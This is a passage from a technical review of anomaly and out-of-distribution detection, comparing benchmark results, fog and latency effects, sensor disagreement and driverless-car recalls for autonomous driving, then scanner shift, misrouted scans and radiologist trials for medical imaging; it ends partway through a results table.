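where n_m is the number of predictions in group m. If a group has an average confidence of 90% but only 60% of its predictions are correct, its gap is 0.3. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend treating calibration as a separate task from ranking. A detector calibrated on a benchmark with many anomalies would in any case give probabilities that are too high where anomalies are rare.

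### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Most benchmarks for anomaly and out-of-distribution detectors record whether an image is unfamiliar, but not whether the main-task model got it wrong. The two labels disagree when the model handles an unfamiliar image correctly or makes a mistake on a familiar one.

| Image | Model's answer | Alarm wanted, if the aim is to detect unfamiliar images | Alarm wanted, if the aim is to detect errors |
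|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | No | No |
| Familiar | Wrong | No | Yes |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Yes | No |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Yes | Yes |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a guard should be scored only against the classifier's errors, since its purpose is to prevent them. They also consider "unfamiliar" too vague to test. When they brightened a set of test photographs in steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious point at which the images became OOD. It is much easier to establish whether an answer is wrong.

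They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes, it typically let more than 7% of the classifier's errors through, because those errors were on familiar images. With changes such as blur or brightness, it missed a larger share of the errors and rejected many correct answers. The ranking of six real detectors also changed depending on whether they were scored on detecting unfamiliar images or errors. All the tests used small everyday photographs and house numbers, so the percentages may not apply to roads or scans.

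The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate on familiar images and always wrong on new classes. If half the images show new classes, the detector catches 94% of the errors. If 1% do, it catches 14%, because most errors are then on familiar images. Real use is probably closer to the second case, which strengthens Guérin and colleagues' argument.

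Jaeger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and propose the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of its guard. AURC is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. If five answers, ranked from most to least trusted, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates after accepting one to five of them are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. A guard that ranked both wrong answers last would score 0.13.

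A score should account for the classifier's accuracy because a worse classifier can make its error detector look better by adding errors that are easy to spot. ConfidNet, an added network that estimates how likely the classifier's answer is to be right, separated right from wrong answers better than Monte Carlo dropout on two photograph datasets. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it scored better on both datasets by AURC, which accounts for that accuracy.

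No method that Jaeger and colleagues tested beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range of failures, but some beat it in particular cases. On microscope images from hospitals absent from the training data, ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.132 against 0.143 for softmax (lower is better). Methods designed for OOD detection were best only when the images came from new classes very different from those in the training data. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) cites four studies, including this one, which found that recent advances in OOD detection did not improve error detection.

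Softmax did little better than guessing in *OpenMIBOOD*, a medical comparison that tested whether scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues instead tested whether scores separate wrong answers from right ones. Softmax confidence suits that task better because it only compares the known classes.

A segmentation can be slightly or badly wrong, so *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2023) judges detectors by how much segmentation quality drops on the scans they accept. Accepting a scan from a new machine then counts much less against a detector if the Dice score drops from 0.90 to 0.88 than if it drops to 0.20.

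The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs even when the model answers correctly is strongest when the correct answer is luck. If a chest X-ray classifier receives a CT slice and happens to name the right disease, the error-based test counts an alarm as a mistake, even though the classifier has no sound basis for its answer and may get the next CT slice wrong. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports a related argument that systems should reject images affected by covariate shift because it usually lowers accuracy substantially. That argument is weaker, because rejecting every brightened photograph in Guérin and colleagues' test would have discarded many correct answers.

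The two sides mostly agree about new classes. Guérin and colleagues accept that a classifier cannot be right about a class it has no label for, so every such image is both unfamiliar and an error. For tests on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving out familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, so that flagging them doesn't affect a detector's score.

Counting the main-task model's errors is the better test under covariate shift, because the model often still works there. But a guard against images of the wrong type should flag them even when the model's answer is right, so counting errors is not enough to test it. Counting the segmentation network's errors is not enough on the road either. The network may correctly label a fallen tree as vegetation, but the vehicle still has to stop.

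## From driving benchmarks to the road

A benchmark result is useful to a developer only if it holds on other roads, and many results do not hold even on a second benchmark. Vehicles also face problems that still images leave out, such as limited braking time, bad weather, conflicting sensor readings and the behaviour of other drivers.

### The same detectors on two sets of obstacles

Shoeb and colleagues list results for 16 methods on both the Obstacle Track and LostAndFound-NoKnown. The table shows six of these methods. PGN scores each pixel by the gradients of the network's loss, which tend to be larger for pixels that fit no known class.

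| Method | Outlier exposure | AUPRC: Obstacle Track | AUPRC: LostAndFound | FPR95: Obstacle Track | FPR95: LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 95.12 | 79.25 | 0.08 | 22.57 |
| UEM | Yes | 94.38 | 81.04 | 0.10 | 1.45 |
| Maximised entropy | Yes | 85.07 | 77.90 | 0.75 | 9.70 |
| PixOOD | No | 88.90 | 85.07 | 0.30 | 4.46 |
| JSRNet | No | 28.09 | 74.17 | 28.86 | 6.59 |
| PGN | No | 16.52 | 69.30 | 19.69 | 9.80 |

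JSRNet probably does better on LostAndFound because the roads there look more like those in the Cityscapes training images. But this can't explain the results for RbA, which does worse on LostAndFound even though that set is closer to its training data.

The pattern goes beyond RbA. All five methods with outlier exposure have a lower AUPRC on LostAndFound than on the Obstacle Track, while nine of the 11 without it have a higher one. The obstacles in the Obstacle Track may look more like the stand-ins used in training, or these five methods may have already scored so well there that they had little room to improve. However, the DINOv2 network from Shoeb and colleagues, which was also trained on stand-ins, did slightly better on LostAndFound.

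RbA's average F1 score, which is computed over whole obstacles, is slightly higher on LostAndFound (59.3 against 57.4). Its losses therefore seem to come mainly from the pixels hardest to detect. If RbA's road mask included just over 5% of the obstacle pixels, FPR95 would rise sharply, as it did for LR, even though RbA still found most obstacles.

The same nine methods rank in the top nine by AUPRC on both test sets, but in a very different order. The rank correlation is 0.80 across all 16 methods but only 0.15 among those nine (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). So a benchmark can help developers rule out weak methods, but the top method on one test set may not be the best on another road.

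Both benchmarks also make the task easier by scoring only a road area marked in advance. In a vehicle, another network usually has to find that area. If that network leaves out the spot where a crate stands, a detector that checks only the road will never examine the crate. Shoeb and colleagues add that the recorded scenes are too simple, largely because of the safety rules for recording them. They argue that future test sets need partly hidden and moving obstacles.

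### Adding fog to the same images

Two test sets differ in obstacles, roads and weather, so comparing results between them does not isolate the effect of weather. Schmidt and colleagues changed only the weather by adding simulated fog to Lost and Found images and keeping the obstacle labels. They tested U3HS and P2F, two segmentation networks that use their own uncertainty to flag unknown objects and do not train on outliers.

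In the usual fog model, the contrast of an object at distance d is multiplied by e^(−βd), so a larger β means thicker fog. The visibility column gives the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. The last column gives the AUROC of a separate detector that recognises the fog itself by comparing the features of the whole image with those of the training images.

| β | Visibility | U3HS: AUPRC | U3HS: FPR95 | P2F: AUPRC | P2F: FPR95 | Fog detection: AUROC |
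|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | – | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 | – |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 | 0.605 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 | 0.703 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 | 0.882 |

P2F hardly changed, but the lightest fog raised U3HS's FPR95 from 26% to 45%. Thicker fog did not raise it further. The fog detector was least reliable in the lightest fog, so it would have given little warning that U3HS had become less trustworthy.

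Schmidt and colleagues argue that failing to detect light fog matters less because light fog has little effect on normal segmentation. On foggy Cityscapes images, P2F's mIoU was 75.8% in the lightest fog and 68.5% in the thickest. Their argument works for labelling roads and cars, but U3HS's false alarms on obstacles rose most in the lightest fog.

The whole-image detector also reacted strongly to harmless changes. It separated Cityscapes from A2D2, another dataset of ordinary driving scenes, with an AUROC of 0.999. A vehicle using this detector might raise an alarm because of a new camera but not because of light mist.

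The experiment covers only two networks. Real fog would probably be harder than simulated fog because it can also put droplets on the lens and make the road wet.

### Ten frames a second at motorway speed

At 130 km/h a car travels 36 metres a second, or 3.6 metres between frames at ten frames a second. In their 2022 survey, Bogdoll and colleagues used that frame rate as one sign that a method could run online.

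The frame rate does not reveal the delay. A system that works on several images at once can finish ten a second and still need 0.3 seconds for each one, during which the car travels 11 metres. The distance needed to brake is

d = v² / (2a),

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 130 km/h and 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, this gives about 82 metres. With the delay, the camera has to capture the obstacle from at least 93 metres away. At 5 m/s² on a wet road, the total rises to about 141 metres. The STU lidar benchmark, by comparison, scores objects only up to 50 metres.

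Few developers report even the frame rate. Of the 50 entries in the 2022 survey's tables, only nine include one, and none of those nine is for a lidar method, although the tables list four. The reported rates range from 5 to 42.7 frames a second, but they can't be compared directly because they also depend on the processor and the image size.

The most accurate methods tend to be large. Three of the five with the highest AUPRC on the Obstacle Track (RbA, UNO and EAM) use a network with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a vehicle. ATTA, which adapts to unfamiliar surroundings while it runs, nearly doubles the computing time. Shoeb and colleagues suggest storing the network's numbers at lower precision or training a smaller network to imitate the large one. Either change could alter the accuracy, so developers would have to rerun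 the benchmark on the modified network.

OOD detection can be fast, however. Li and colleagues describe a lidar method that uses energy scores and runs at 76 frames a second on an Nvidia GTX 1060, an ordinary graphics card. They note that researchers often ignore speed when testing OOD detectors.

### What video adds

Unlike a single image, video can show whether the car ahead is braking. It can also show a swerve or two vehicles on a collision course, even when every object in the scene is familiar.

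In *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested such a detector on real dashcam recordings from several parts of the world, including night scenes and snow. Each video ran at ten frames a second and contained one anomaly, such as a collision or a car leaving the road. They trained the detector on 3,275 videos, using only the frames before the anomaly began, and tested it on another 1,490.

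The Xen system has three parts. One predicts and reconstructs whole scenes, another models how pairs of road users move relative to each other, and the third predicts the path of each road user. The third part gives a high anomaly score when successive predictions of a car's position are inconsistent. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, merges the scores.

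| Method | AUROC, all anomalies | Camera car involved | Only others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction alone | 0.679 | 0.730 | 0.608 |
| Path prediction alone | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.656 |
| Best earlier combination | 0.684 | 0.734 | 0.613 |
| Xen | 0.751 | 0.779 | 0.713 |

Xen is clearly better than the earlier methods, but with an AUROC of 0.751 it is still far from reliable. Accidents between other road users are harder to detect because they often fill only a small part of the image.

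Earlier studies often reported better results because they rescaled the scores in each video to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a detector scores normal frames 0.2 and anomalous frames 0.5 in one video, but 0.8 and 1.5 in another. No single threshold works for both, since 0.5 is lower than 0.8. After rescaling, every normal frame scores 0 and every anomalous frame scores 1, so the detector looks perfect. A moving vehicle cannot rescale this way because it would need to know the highest score in advance. Ji and colleagues therefore left this step out.

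Their labels mark an anomaly as starting when it becomes inevitable. This is often before the crash, but an alarm then may still be too late to prevent it. The test is also a poor measure of false alarms on ordinary journeys, because every video contains an anomaly.

In *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues (2024) studied one dangerous behaviour, sudden braking by the car ahead. They trained on more than 30,000 simulated frames of normal driving and tested on 13 simulated scenarios. Their method examines only the boxes that an object detector draws around vehicles. With perfect boxes, its AUROC for whole frames was 0.79. With boxes from a real object detector, it fell to 0.67, which means the detector caused much of the error.

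With detected boxes, the AUROC was 0.57 on a sunny highway and 0.77 on a rainy one. With perfect boxes on the rainy highway, the frame-level AUROC reached 0.92, but the pixel-level FPR95 was 99% because some anomalous pixels scored close to zero. Among the configurations compared, the method did best when it relied on the apparent movement between frames and ignored its predictions of the next image.

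### Rain, radar echoes and disagreement between sensors

Lidar works in the dark, but rain makes its measurements sparser, noisier and weaker. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a detector that learns to group dry scans close together and push rainy ones away. A scan's distance from the centre of the dry group then measures how much rain has degraded it. In simulation, this distance had a rank correlation of up to 0.82 with rainfall. It could signal when a vehicle should rely less on its lidar, but it would not locate an obstacle hidden by rain.

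Researchers have often tested lidar detectors by inserting simulated objects into real scans. Li and colleagues cite the objection that inserted objects can reflect light differently from real ones and lack the natural gaps that appear where something blocks the beam. A detector may learn these differences, much as an image detector can learn to spot pasted objects.

Radar is less affected by weather but produces false echoes called ghost targets. One method treats two echoes at almost the same range as a likely vehicle and its ghost, because two real vehicles usually differ more in range. Its evaluation used only a simulated three-lane highway. A more general method, which uses features such as speed and neighbouring echoes, correctly classified 91.2% of 36,916 radar detections.

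Another approach checks each radar point against nearby lidar points. Its developers also used lidar to decide which radar targets were ghosts, so the test measures how well the method agrees with lidar. But radar waves can bounce around a parked van and reveal a vehicle that lidar cannot detect. An object that only radar detects may therefore be a ghost or a real vehicle about to emerge.

The designer must decide what to do when sensors disagree. Suppose two sensors make independent errors, and each misses 10% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases.

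| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 1% |
| Alarm if either sensor flags something | 1% | 2% |
| Alarm only if both do | 19% | 0.01% |

Bogdoll and colleagues argue that combining sensors can widen the range of anomalies a vehicle detects and reduce false alarms. Neither simple rule in the table achieves both, so a combined system also has to learn when each sensor is reliable. In practice, the sensors' errors are not independent. Heavy rain degrades cameras and lidar at the same time, which would make the 1% in the table too optimistic.

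### Unusual behaviour and unusual crowds

The 2022 survey found that methods for "collective" anomalies, in which ordinary objects appear in unusual numbers, lagged behind methods for other types. Scoring each pixel is little use here, since every person in a demonstration looks like a normal pedestrian. One method counts the objects of each class and measures how far the counts differ from those in the training scenes. The sign of its score shows whether there are more people than usual or fewer. Its developers tested it by comparing whole collections of street scenes, which is much easier than recognising one unusual crowd.

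Simple physical measures are already quite useful for assessing behaviour. Rahmani and colleagues describe two such measures. Time-to-collision is the distance to another road user divided by the closing speed. The brake threat number is the deceleration needed to avoid a crash divided by the maximum available. Suppose a car closes on a stopped lorry at 20 m/s from 50 metres away. The time-to-collision is 2.5 seconds, and the car needs to brake at 4 m/s². If it can manage 8 m/s², the brake threat number is 0.5. On a slippery road where it can manage only 4 m/s², the time-to-collision is the same, but the brake threat number is 1 and there is no margin left.

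More recent work extends this approach to situations nobody listed in advance. Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, searched 100 hours of test drives on public roads in Europe. They divided the recordings into six-second windows and described each by its changes in speed, lane keeping, collision risk, weather and road surface. They measured speed changes relative to the starting speed, so braking from 30 to 10 km/h counted as more extreme (0.67) than braking from 200 to 180 km/h (0.1).

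Their detector, a version of the isolation forest, cuts the data at random until each window stands alone. Unusual windows usually need fewer cuts. The score is

s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of cuts and c the number expected for a sample of that size. For samples of 256 windows, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 cuts to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes five scores 0.71. The newer version first passes the data through neural networks with random weights, which can make some anomalies easier to isolate.

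Le and colleagues had no true labels, so they wrote rules for identifying suspicious windows of driving data, such as those with poor lane keeping in severe rain. Of the 100 windows their method scored highest, 84 matched a rule, compared with 65 for an ordinary isolation forest. One high-scoring case was hard braking after the car in front changed lane without signalling.

The 84 matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the rules used the same measurements as the detector. It is also unclear why 12 of the 100 randomly chosen baseline windows matched a rule, when Le and colleagues report that the rules flagged only about 2% of the data. They acknowledge that the rules cannot cover every real anomaly. The method could still help select recordings for engineers to examine.

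Work on unusual crowds has advanced less. Schmidt and colleagues include such crowds in their 2025 classification, but their experiments cover unknown objects, changes in appearance and sensor faults. Shin's 2026 tests of language models, described earlier, included familiar road users in dangerous situations, but only as written descriptions.

### Failures to perceive and failures to decide

Rahmani and colleagues separate edge cases in perception from those in planning and control. Accidents involving driverless vehicles show why the distinction matters, although the cause is not always clear to outside observers.

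In May 2025 Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because the vehicles could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Poor perception is a plausible cause, since a chain returns few laser points and fills few pixels. But a collision alone does not show whether the software missed the barrier or detected it and misjudged it.

Other recalls more clearly involved errors in prediction or planning. Amazon's Zoox recalled 270 driverless vehicles the same month, after one in Las Vegas wrongly predicted the movement of a car approaching from the side. In an earlier case, two Waymo vehicles hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an odd angle, because the software misjudged where it would go. In 2024 another Waymo vehicle hit a telephone pole in an alley after its software underestimated how much damage hitting the pole would do.

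In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its vehicles had driven past stopped school buses. In one case in Atlanta, a vehicle stopped, then drove around the bus while children were getting off. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the vehicle's position. If so, the vehicle detected the bus but not the signals that required it to stay stopped.

In January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the taxi detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before the impact. US regulators opened an investigation into whether it had been cautious enough for the location. As in the earlier example of a child behind a parked car, the question is whether it should have been driving more slowly.

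Perception and decision can also fail together. Ji and colleagues cite an October 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The driverless car ran over her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her along.

Cars, trucks, buses, poles and people are all among the 19 Cityscapes classes, so a detector for unknown objects probably would not have prevented most of these incidents, even with a perfect benchmark score. The incidents involving chains and gates are the most likely exceptions. These cases can't show how common each kind of failure is, because recalls leave out most near misses and every obstacle the vehicles handled correctly.

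### The case for maps, several sensors and fleet data

Operators of driverless fleets can argue that they do not need to rely heavily on a dedicated anomaly detector. A detailed map records the road surface, the kerbs and permanent objects. If lidar measures something half a metre high in a lane the map shows as clear, the vehicle can avoid it without knowing that it is a crate. Shoeb and colleagues leave open whether it is more efficient to find the road first and then look for objects on it, or to build OOD detection into the segmentation network.

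This approach works best for solid objects that rise clearly above the road surface. A thin chain may return too few points, and a map can be wrong. After the collision with the telephone pole, Waymo also had to add a missing road edge to its map. Height is also not enough to determine how the vehicle should respond, since a plastic bag and a rock may have the same outline but only the rock justifies hard braking.

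Fleet data help because a fleet meets rare events more often than a single driver does. If a certain obstacle appears once every 10 million kilometres, a person driving 15,000 kilometres a year would meet it, on average, once in about 670 years. A fleet that covers a million kilometres a week would meet it about every ten weeks, and the company could then correct the software in every vehicle. But the Good–Turing estimate described earlier implies that new kinds of obstacle may keep appearing.

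Learning from a fleet also requires a way to find the few unusual minutes among thousands of hours of recordings. Rahmani and colleagues note that detection in the vehicle can limit data collection to unusual scenes. Fleet data therefore reduce the need for a detector that controls the vehicle but create a need for one that selects recordings. If that detector misses an obstacle, the company may not learn of the miss until a vehicle hits the obstacle.

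The operators' strongest evidence is their safety record. Waymo's own comparison, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) without a human driver and found lower rates of injury crashes than for human drivers. This is good evidence about the whole system where Waymo operates, but most of that driving was in ordinary traffic. If one kind of obstacle caused a serious crash once every billion kilometres, a fleet would still have a 91% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash.

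## From medical benchmarks to the hospital

In a survey of 149 studies, Liu and colleagues found that researchers still test most lesion detectors mainly in research settings. They attribute the slow move into clinics to poor transfer between hospitals, inconsistent evaluation and outputs that are hard to interpret. A heatmap shows a clinician where a detector found something unusual, but few studies have checked whether such maps reflect what produced the detector's score. A detector that works well when a hospital installs it can get worse as scanners and patients change, so Liu and colleagues want hospitals to keep monitoring it.

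### When healthy scans look abnormal

Two hospitals can image the same organ with different scanners, protocols and reconstruction software, which affect the contrast, noise and sharpness of the image. Hong and colleagues note that a chest X-ray taken from the front also differs from one taken from behind. A detector trained at one hospital may react to such differences as strongly as to a disease.

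Suppose healthy scans at one hospital have anomaly scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 13.3 flags 5% of them. If small lesions add 4 points to the score, the detector finds 64% of them. A second hospital has a noisier scanner, and its healthy scans average 14 with a standard deviation of 4. At the old threshold, the detector flags 57% of the healthy patients there. Raising the threshold to 20.6 lowers that share to 5%, but the detector then finds only 26% of the small lesions.

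A scanner that produces smoother images could cause the opposite problem. If it lowered every score at the first hospital by 3 points, the detector would find only 13% of the small lesions. It would also raise hardly any false alarms, so the staff might not notice that anything was wrong.

Whether a scan is normal also depends on the patient's age. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection*, trained a detector on CT scans of 34,085 healthy people with an average age of 43. The emergency patients in their tests were about 60 on average. Brains shrink with age, so the same scan could be normal for an old patient but a sign of early degenerative disease in a young one. The detector was not given patients' ages, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it may need them to classify such scans correctly.

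The colour of a microscope slide varies with the laboratory's staining and the scanner, even when the diagnosis is the same. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* that a single slide can contain tumour, fat, inflammation and healthy tissue. A detector therefore has to cope with large differences within one slide as well as between laboratories.

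### Misrouted images and unexpected diseases

*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes how errors in image-archiving systems send scans of other body parts to software for analysing lungs.

Rejecting such images may not require a sophisticated detector. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, used 61,143 images to compare two methods of distinguishing ordinary photographs of the retina from other images, including brain MRI, chest X-rays and other kinds of eye image. One detector used 39 simple measurements, such as how round the bright area was and whether the corners were dark. The other was ResNet-18, a standard neural network. Both had an AUROC of 1.000. On the external test set, at the lowest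 resolution, the simple detector was 99.9% accurate and the network 99.7%.

The accuracy figure is less informative than it looks because only 597 of the 15,234 external images were valid retinal photographs. An error rate of 0.1% means about 15 mistakes, and if all of them were rejected retinal photographs, the detector would have rejected 2.5% of the valid images. The invalid images were ultra-wide-field retinal images, skin photographs and bowel endoscopy images, and the detectors had been trained on all three types.

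The simple detector took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the network took 183, but 173 of those were spent loading the network and the image. Without loading, the network was faster, at 10 milliseconds compared with 16 for the simple detector. The simple detector's speed advantage would therefore matter mainly on a computer that has to reload the software for every image.

Scans that show the right body part but an unexpected disease are harder to detect than scans of the wrong body part. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan studied a network that outlines lung tumours on CT. It usually outlined a tumour-like region even in scans without lung cancer, so they used the features around that region to decide whether the scan was suitable. In a test covering 2,232 scans, the AUROC was above 0.99 for scans of kidney cancer and healthy abdomens, and above 0.93 for chest scans of patients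 with other conditions, such as a blood clot in the lung.

Their detector needs labelled examples of unsuitable scans, but 20 of these and 20 suitable ones can be enough. They defend this choice by arguing that hospitals can predict many common failures, such as a scan of the wrong body part. The detector also had an AUROC above 0.94 on two types of scan it had not trained on, COVID-19 and breast cancer. This is encouraging, but two types are too few to show that it would recognise unexpected diseases in general. If the network finds no tumour, the detector gives the scan the highest possible score. A scan from a patient whose tumour had disappeared after treatment could therefore trigger an alarm.

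Kahya and colleagues tested their detector, ZIO, on more than 14,700 slides covering a wider range of difficulty. ZIO uses a network pretrained on pathology images and text. It represents each known disease by averaging the features of one example slide and a written description, then flags slides that resemble none of these averages. The known diseases were the two most common types of lung cancer. The last column gives the share of unsuitable slides that ZIO accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of suitable ones.

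| Slides that ZIO should reject | AUROC | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Different type of stain | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Brain cancer | 0.99 | 5% |
| Colon cancer | 0.99 | 6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 25% |
| Cancer of the womb | 0.94 | 38% |
| Lung tissue with benign changes that resemble cancer | 0.97 | not listed |
| Rare lung cancers | 0.87 | not listed |

ZIO did better than the 40 existing detectors in the comparison. But rare lung cancers remained the hardest test in the table, and the best existing detector listed had an AUROC of 0.80 on them. A classifier with only two lung cancer labels is likely to receive slides of these rare cancers.

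Differences between laboratories do not seem to explain the results for other organs. The slides of brain, colon, breast and womb cancer in the table came from the same research consortium as the familiar lung slides, and ZIO's AUROC for breast cancer was also about 0.95 on slides from two other consortia. In the table's two lung tests, however, the familiar and unfamiliar slides came from different consortia, so part of ZIO's success there may reflect how laboratories prepared the slides.

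### The colour of a missed object

Detectors can also miss foreign objects that a person would find obvious. In a psychology experiment, people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in software. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether 40 detectors could flag photographs that contained these objects.

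Most detectors did better when the object was similar in colour to the lesions. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The photographs with red objects might also have differed in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts digitally. Most detectors again did better on the lesion-coloured versions than on the black ones.

An experiment on chest X-rays tested the cause more directly. The researchers trained one group of networks to recognise enlarged hearts on ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, and another on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts. They then added a small square to each test image. For the networks trained on bright hearts, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was on average 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. For those trained on dark hearts, it was 4.3% lower for the brightest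 squares than for the darkest. How easily the detector found a square depended on the features the network had learned to use.

A likely explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to features that vary widely in training. Anthony and colleagues found that colour changes tended to affect these features, so even a large change could add little to the score. Removing the five most colour-sensitive combinations of features narrowed the gap for several detectors. They needed images of coloured objects to find these combinations, but the combinations they found with colour charts also worked for ink.

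In the real skin photographs, detectors based on internal features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the object's colour was unlike the lesion's. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence lost only 1.5. But detectors that performed well on lesion-coloured objects tended to lose more, and weak ones had less room to fall, so the smaller drop does not make confidence a safer choice.

Purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. The study varied mainly colour and brightness, so it does not show that detectors also miss diseases that look unlike the lesions a classifier has learned. That would be worth testing, since an unexpected disease may not resemble those lesions.

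### The best detector depends on its purpose

Developers usually build a guard from the classifier it protects. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, questioned this practice using fetal ultrasound images. Their main classifier identifies which of four standard views an image shows: abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They trained other classifiers on the same images to identify the scanner, the type of ultrasound image or the mother's weight group. They combined the four tasks with eight ways of measuring uncertainty and repeated each combination five times, for a total of 160 models.

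The scanner classifier was best at detecting changes in image quality with almost every uncertainty measure, both in images from another site with similar equipment and in images from less advanced scanners in Africa. This is probably because a network must learn scanners' texture and noise to identify them. The classifier of standard views was clearly best at detecting unfamiliar views of the baby from the original collection. For unfamiliar views from the other site, the scanner classifier was slightly better, perhaps because some of those images also came from different ultrasound probes or settings.

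Wong and colleagues then let the main classifier decline to answer when uncertainty was high, and measured its accuracy on the remaining images. The main classifier's own uncertainty generally worked best for this, even on the image-quality changes that the scanner classifier had detected better. This supports the earlier argument that detecting unfamiliar images and detecting errors are different tasks.

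A hospital might therefore want two detectors, one based on the scanner to warn technical staff that incoming images have changed, and one based on the main classifier to select which images a clinician should read. The study covers only one medical application, so the scanner task may not be the best choice for others.

### Training images that cannot leave the developer

A hospital could check a new scan by comparing it with the classifier's training images, but it seldom has them. The dataset may be too large to send, it may contain confidential patient data, or the developer may not want to share it. Most detectors instead use a summary of the training data, such as the mean and variance of its features, which loses detail.

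Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, describe a way to use the training images without moving them. They train a network to separate one new scan from all the training images and count how long this takes. An unusual scan should be easy to separate, while a familiar one should take longer because it looks like many of the others. The steps for each scan are:

1. The developer sends the hospital a copy of the network.
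2. The hospital trains its copy to label the new scan "1", while the developer trains another copy to label the training images "0".
3. The hospital returns its copy, and the developer combines the two sets of parameters: θ = 0.8 · θ_developer + 0.2 · θ_hospital.
4. They repeat this until the network has labelled the new scan correctly in five successive checks and labels at least 85% of the training images correctly.

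The number of rounds is the score, and a low number means the scan is OOD. If each side takes only one training step per round and the weights match the amounts of data, the result is the same as training on all the images in one place. To save communication, Wagner and colleagues take many steps per round, so their method only approximates this. They also crop and flip the new scan at random, because otherwise the network could memorise it.

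A further version compares the scan only with training images of the disease that the classifier has predicted. Wagner and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays with pacemakers, skin photographs with rulers and breast ultrasound images with written labels. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best other detector. On the tumour-cell benchmark from *OpenMIBOOD*, it reached 0.98 for images from other medical fields but only 0.69 for other tumour types and laboratories. That was still the best result in the comparison, but access to the training images evidently does not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar diseases.

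Each scan took between 40 seconds and 4 minutes to process. At two minutes each, 1,000 scans would take 33 hours, so a large hospital would have to run several at once. The hospital would also depend on the developer's computers for every check. No image leaves the hospital, but the hospital sends back parameters trained on a single patient's scan, which could in principle reveal something about that scan.

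Other detectors need less from the developer. ZIO needs one example slide and a description for each known disease, and Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's method needs about 40 labelled scans. A hospital could collect this material itself, though so few examples cannot represent everything in the original training set.

### What happened when radiologists used a detector

Two studies from 2022 tested detectors with radiologists reading head CT scans. In *Faster and Better* (Finck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2022), four neuroradiologists each read 80 scans twice, once with the detector and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans were normal. The detector had learned from 191 normal scans how bright each point in the brain should be. It labelled each scan normal, inconclusive or pathological, and highlighted the unusual points.

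Lee and colleagues tested whether a detector could move emergencies to the front of the queue. They used 1,795 consecutive scans from the emergency department of a hospital that had not supplied any training data. Two radiologists read the scans in batches of about 23, with and without the detector's reordering.

| Measure | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Finck: mean reporting time | 65.1 s | 54.9 s |
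| Finck: findings missed, of 356 | 30 | 17 |
| Finck: scans misjudged as normal or abnormal, of 320 | 11 | 3 |
| Lee: median wait, all emergencies | 422.5 s | 70.5 s |
| Lee: median wait, emergencies the detector missed | 358 s | 450 s |
| Lee: median wait, non-emergencies | 327 s | 365 s |
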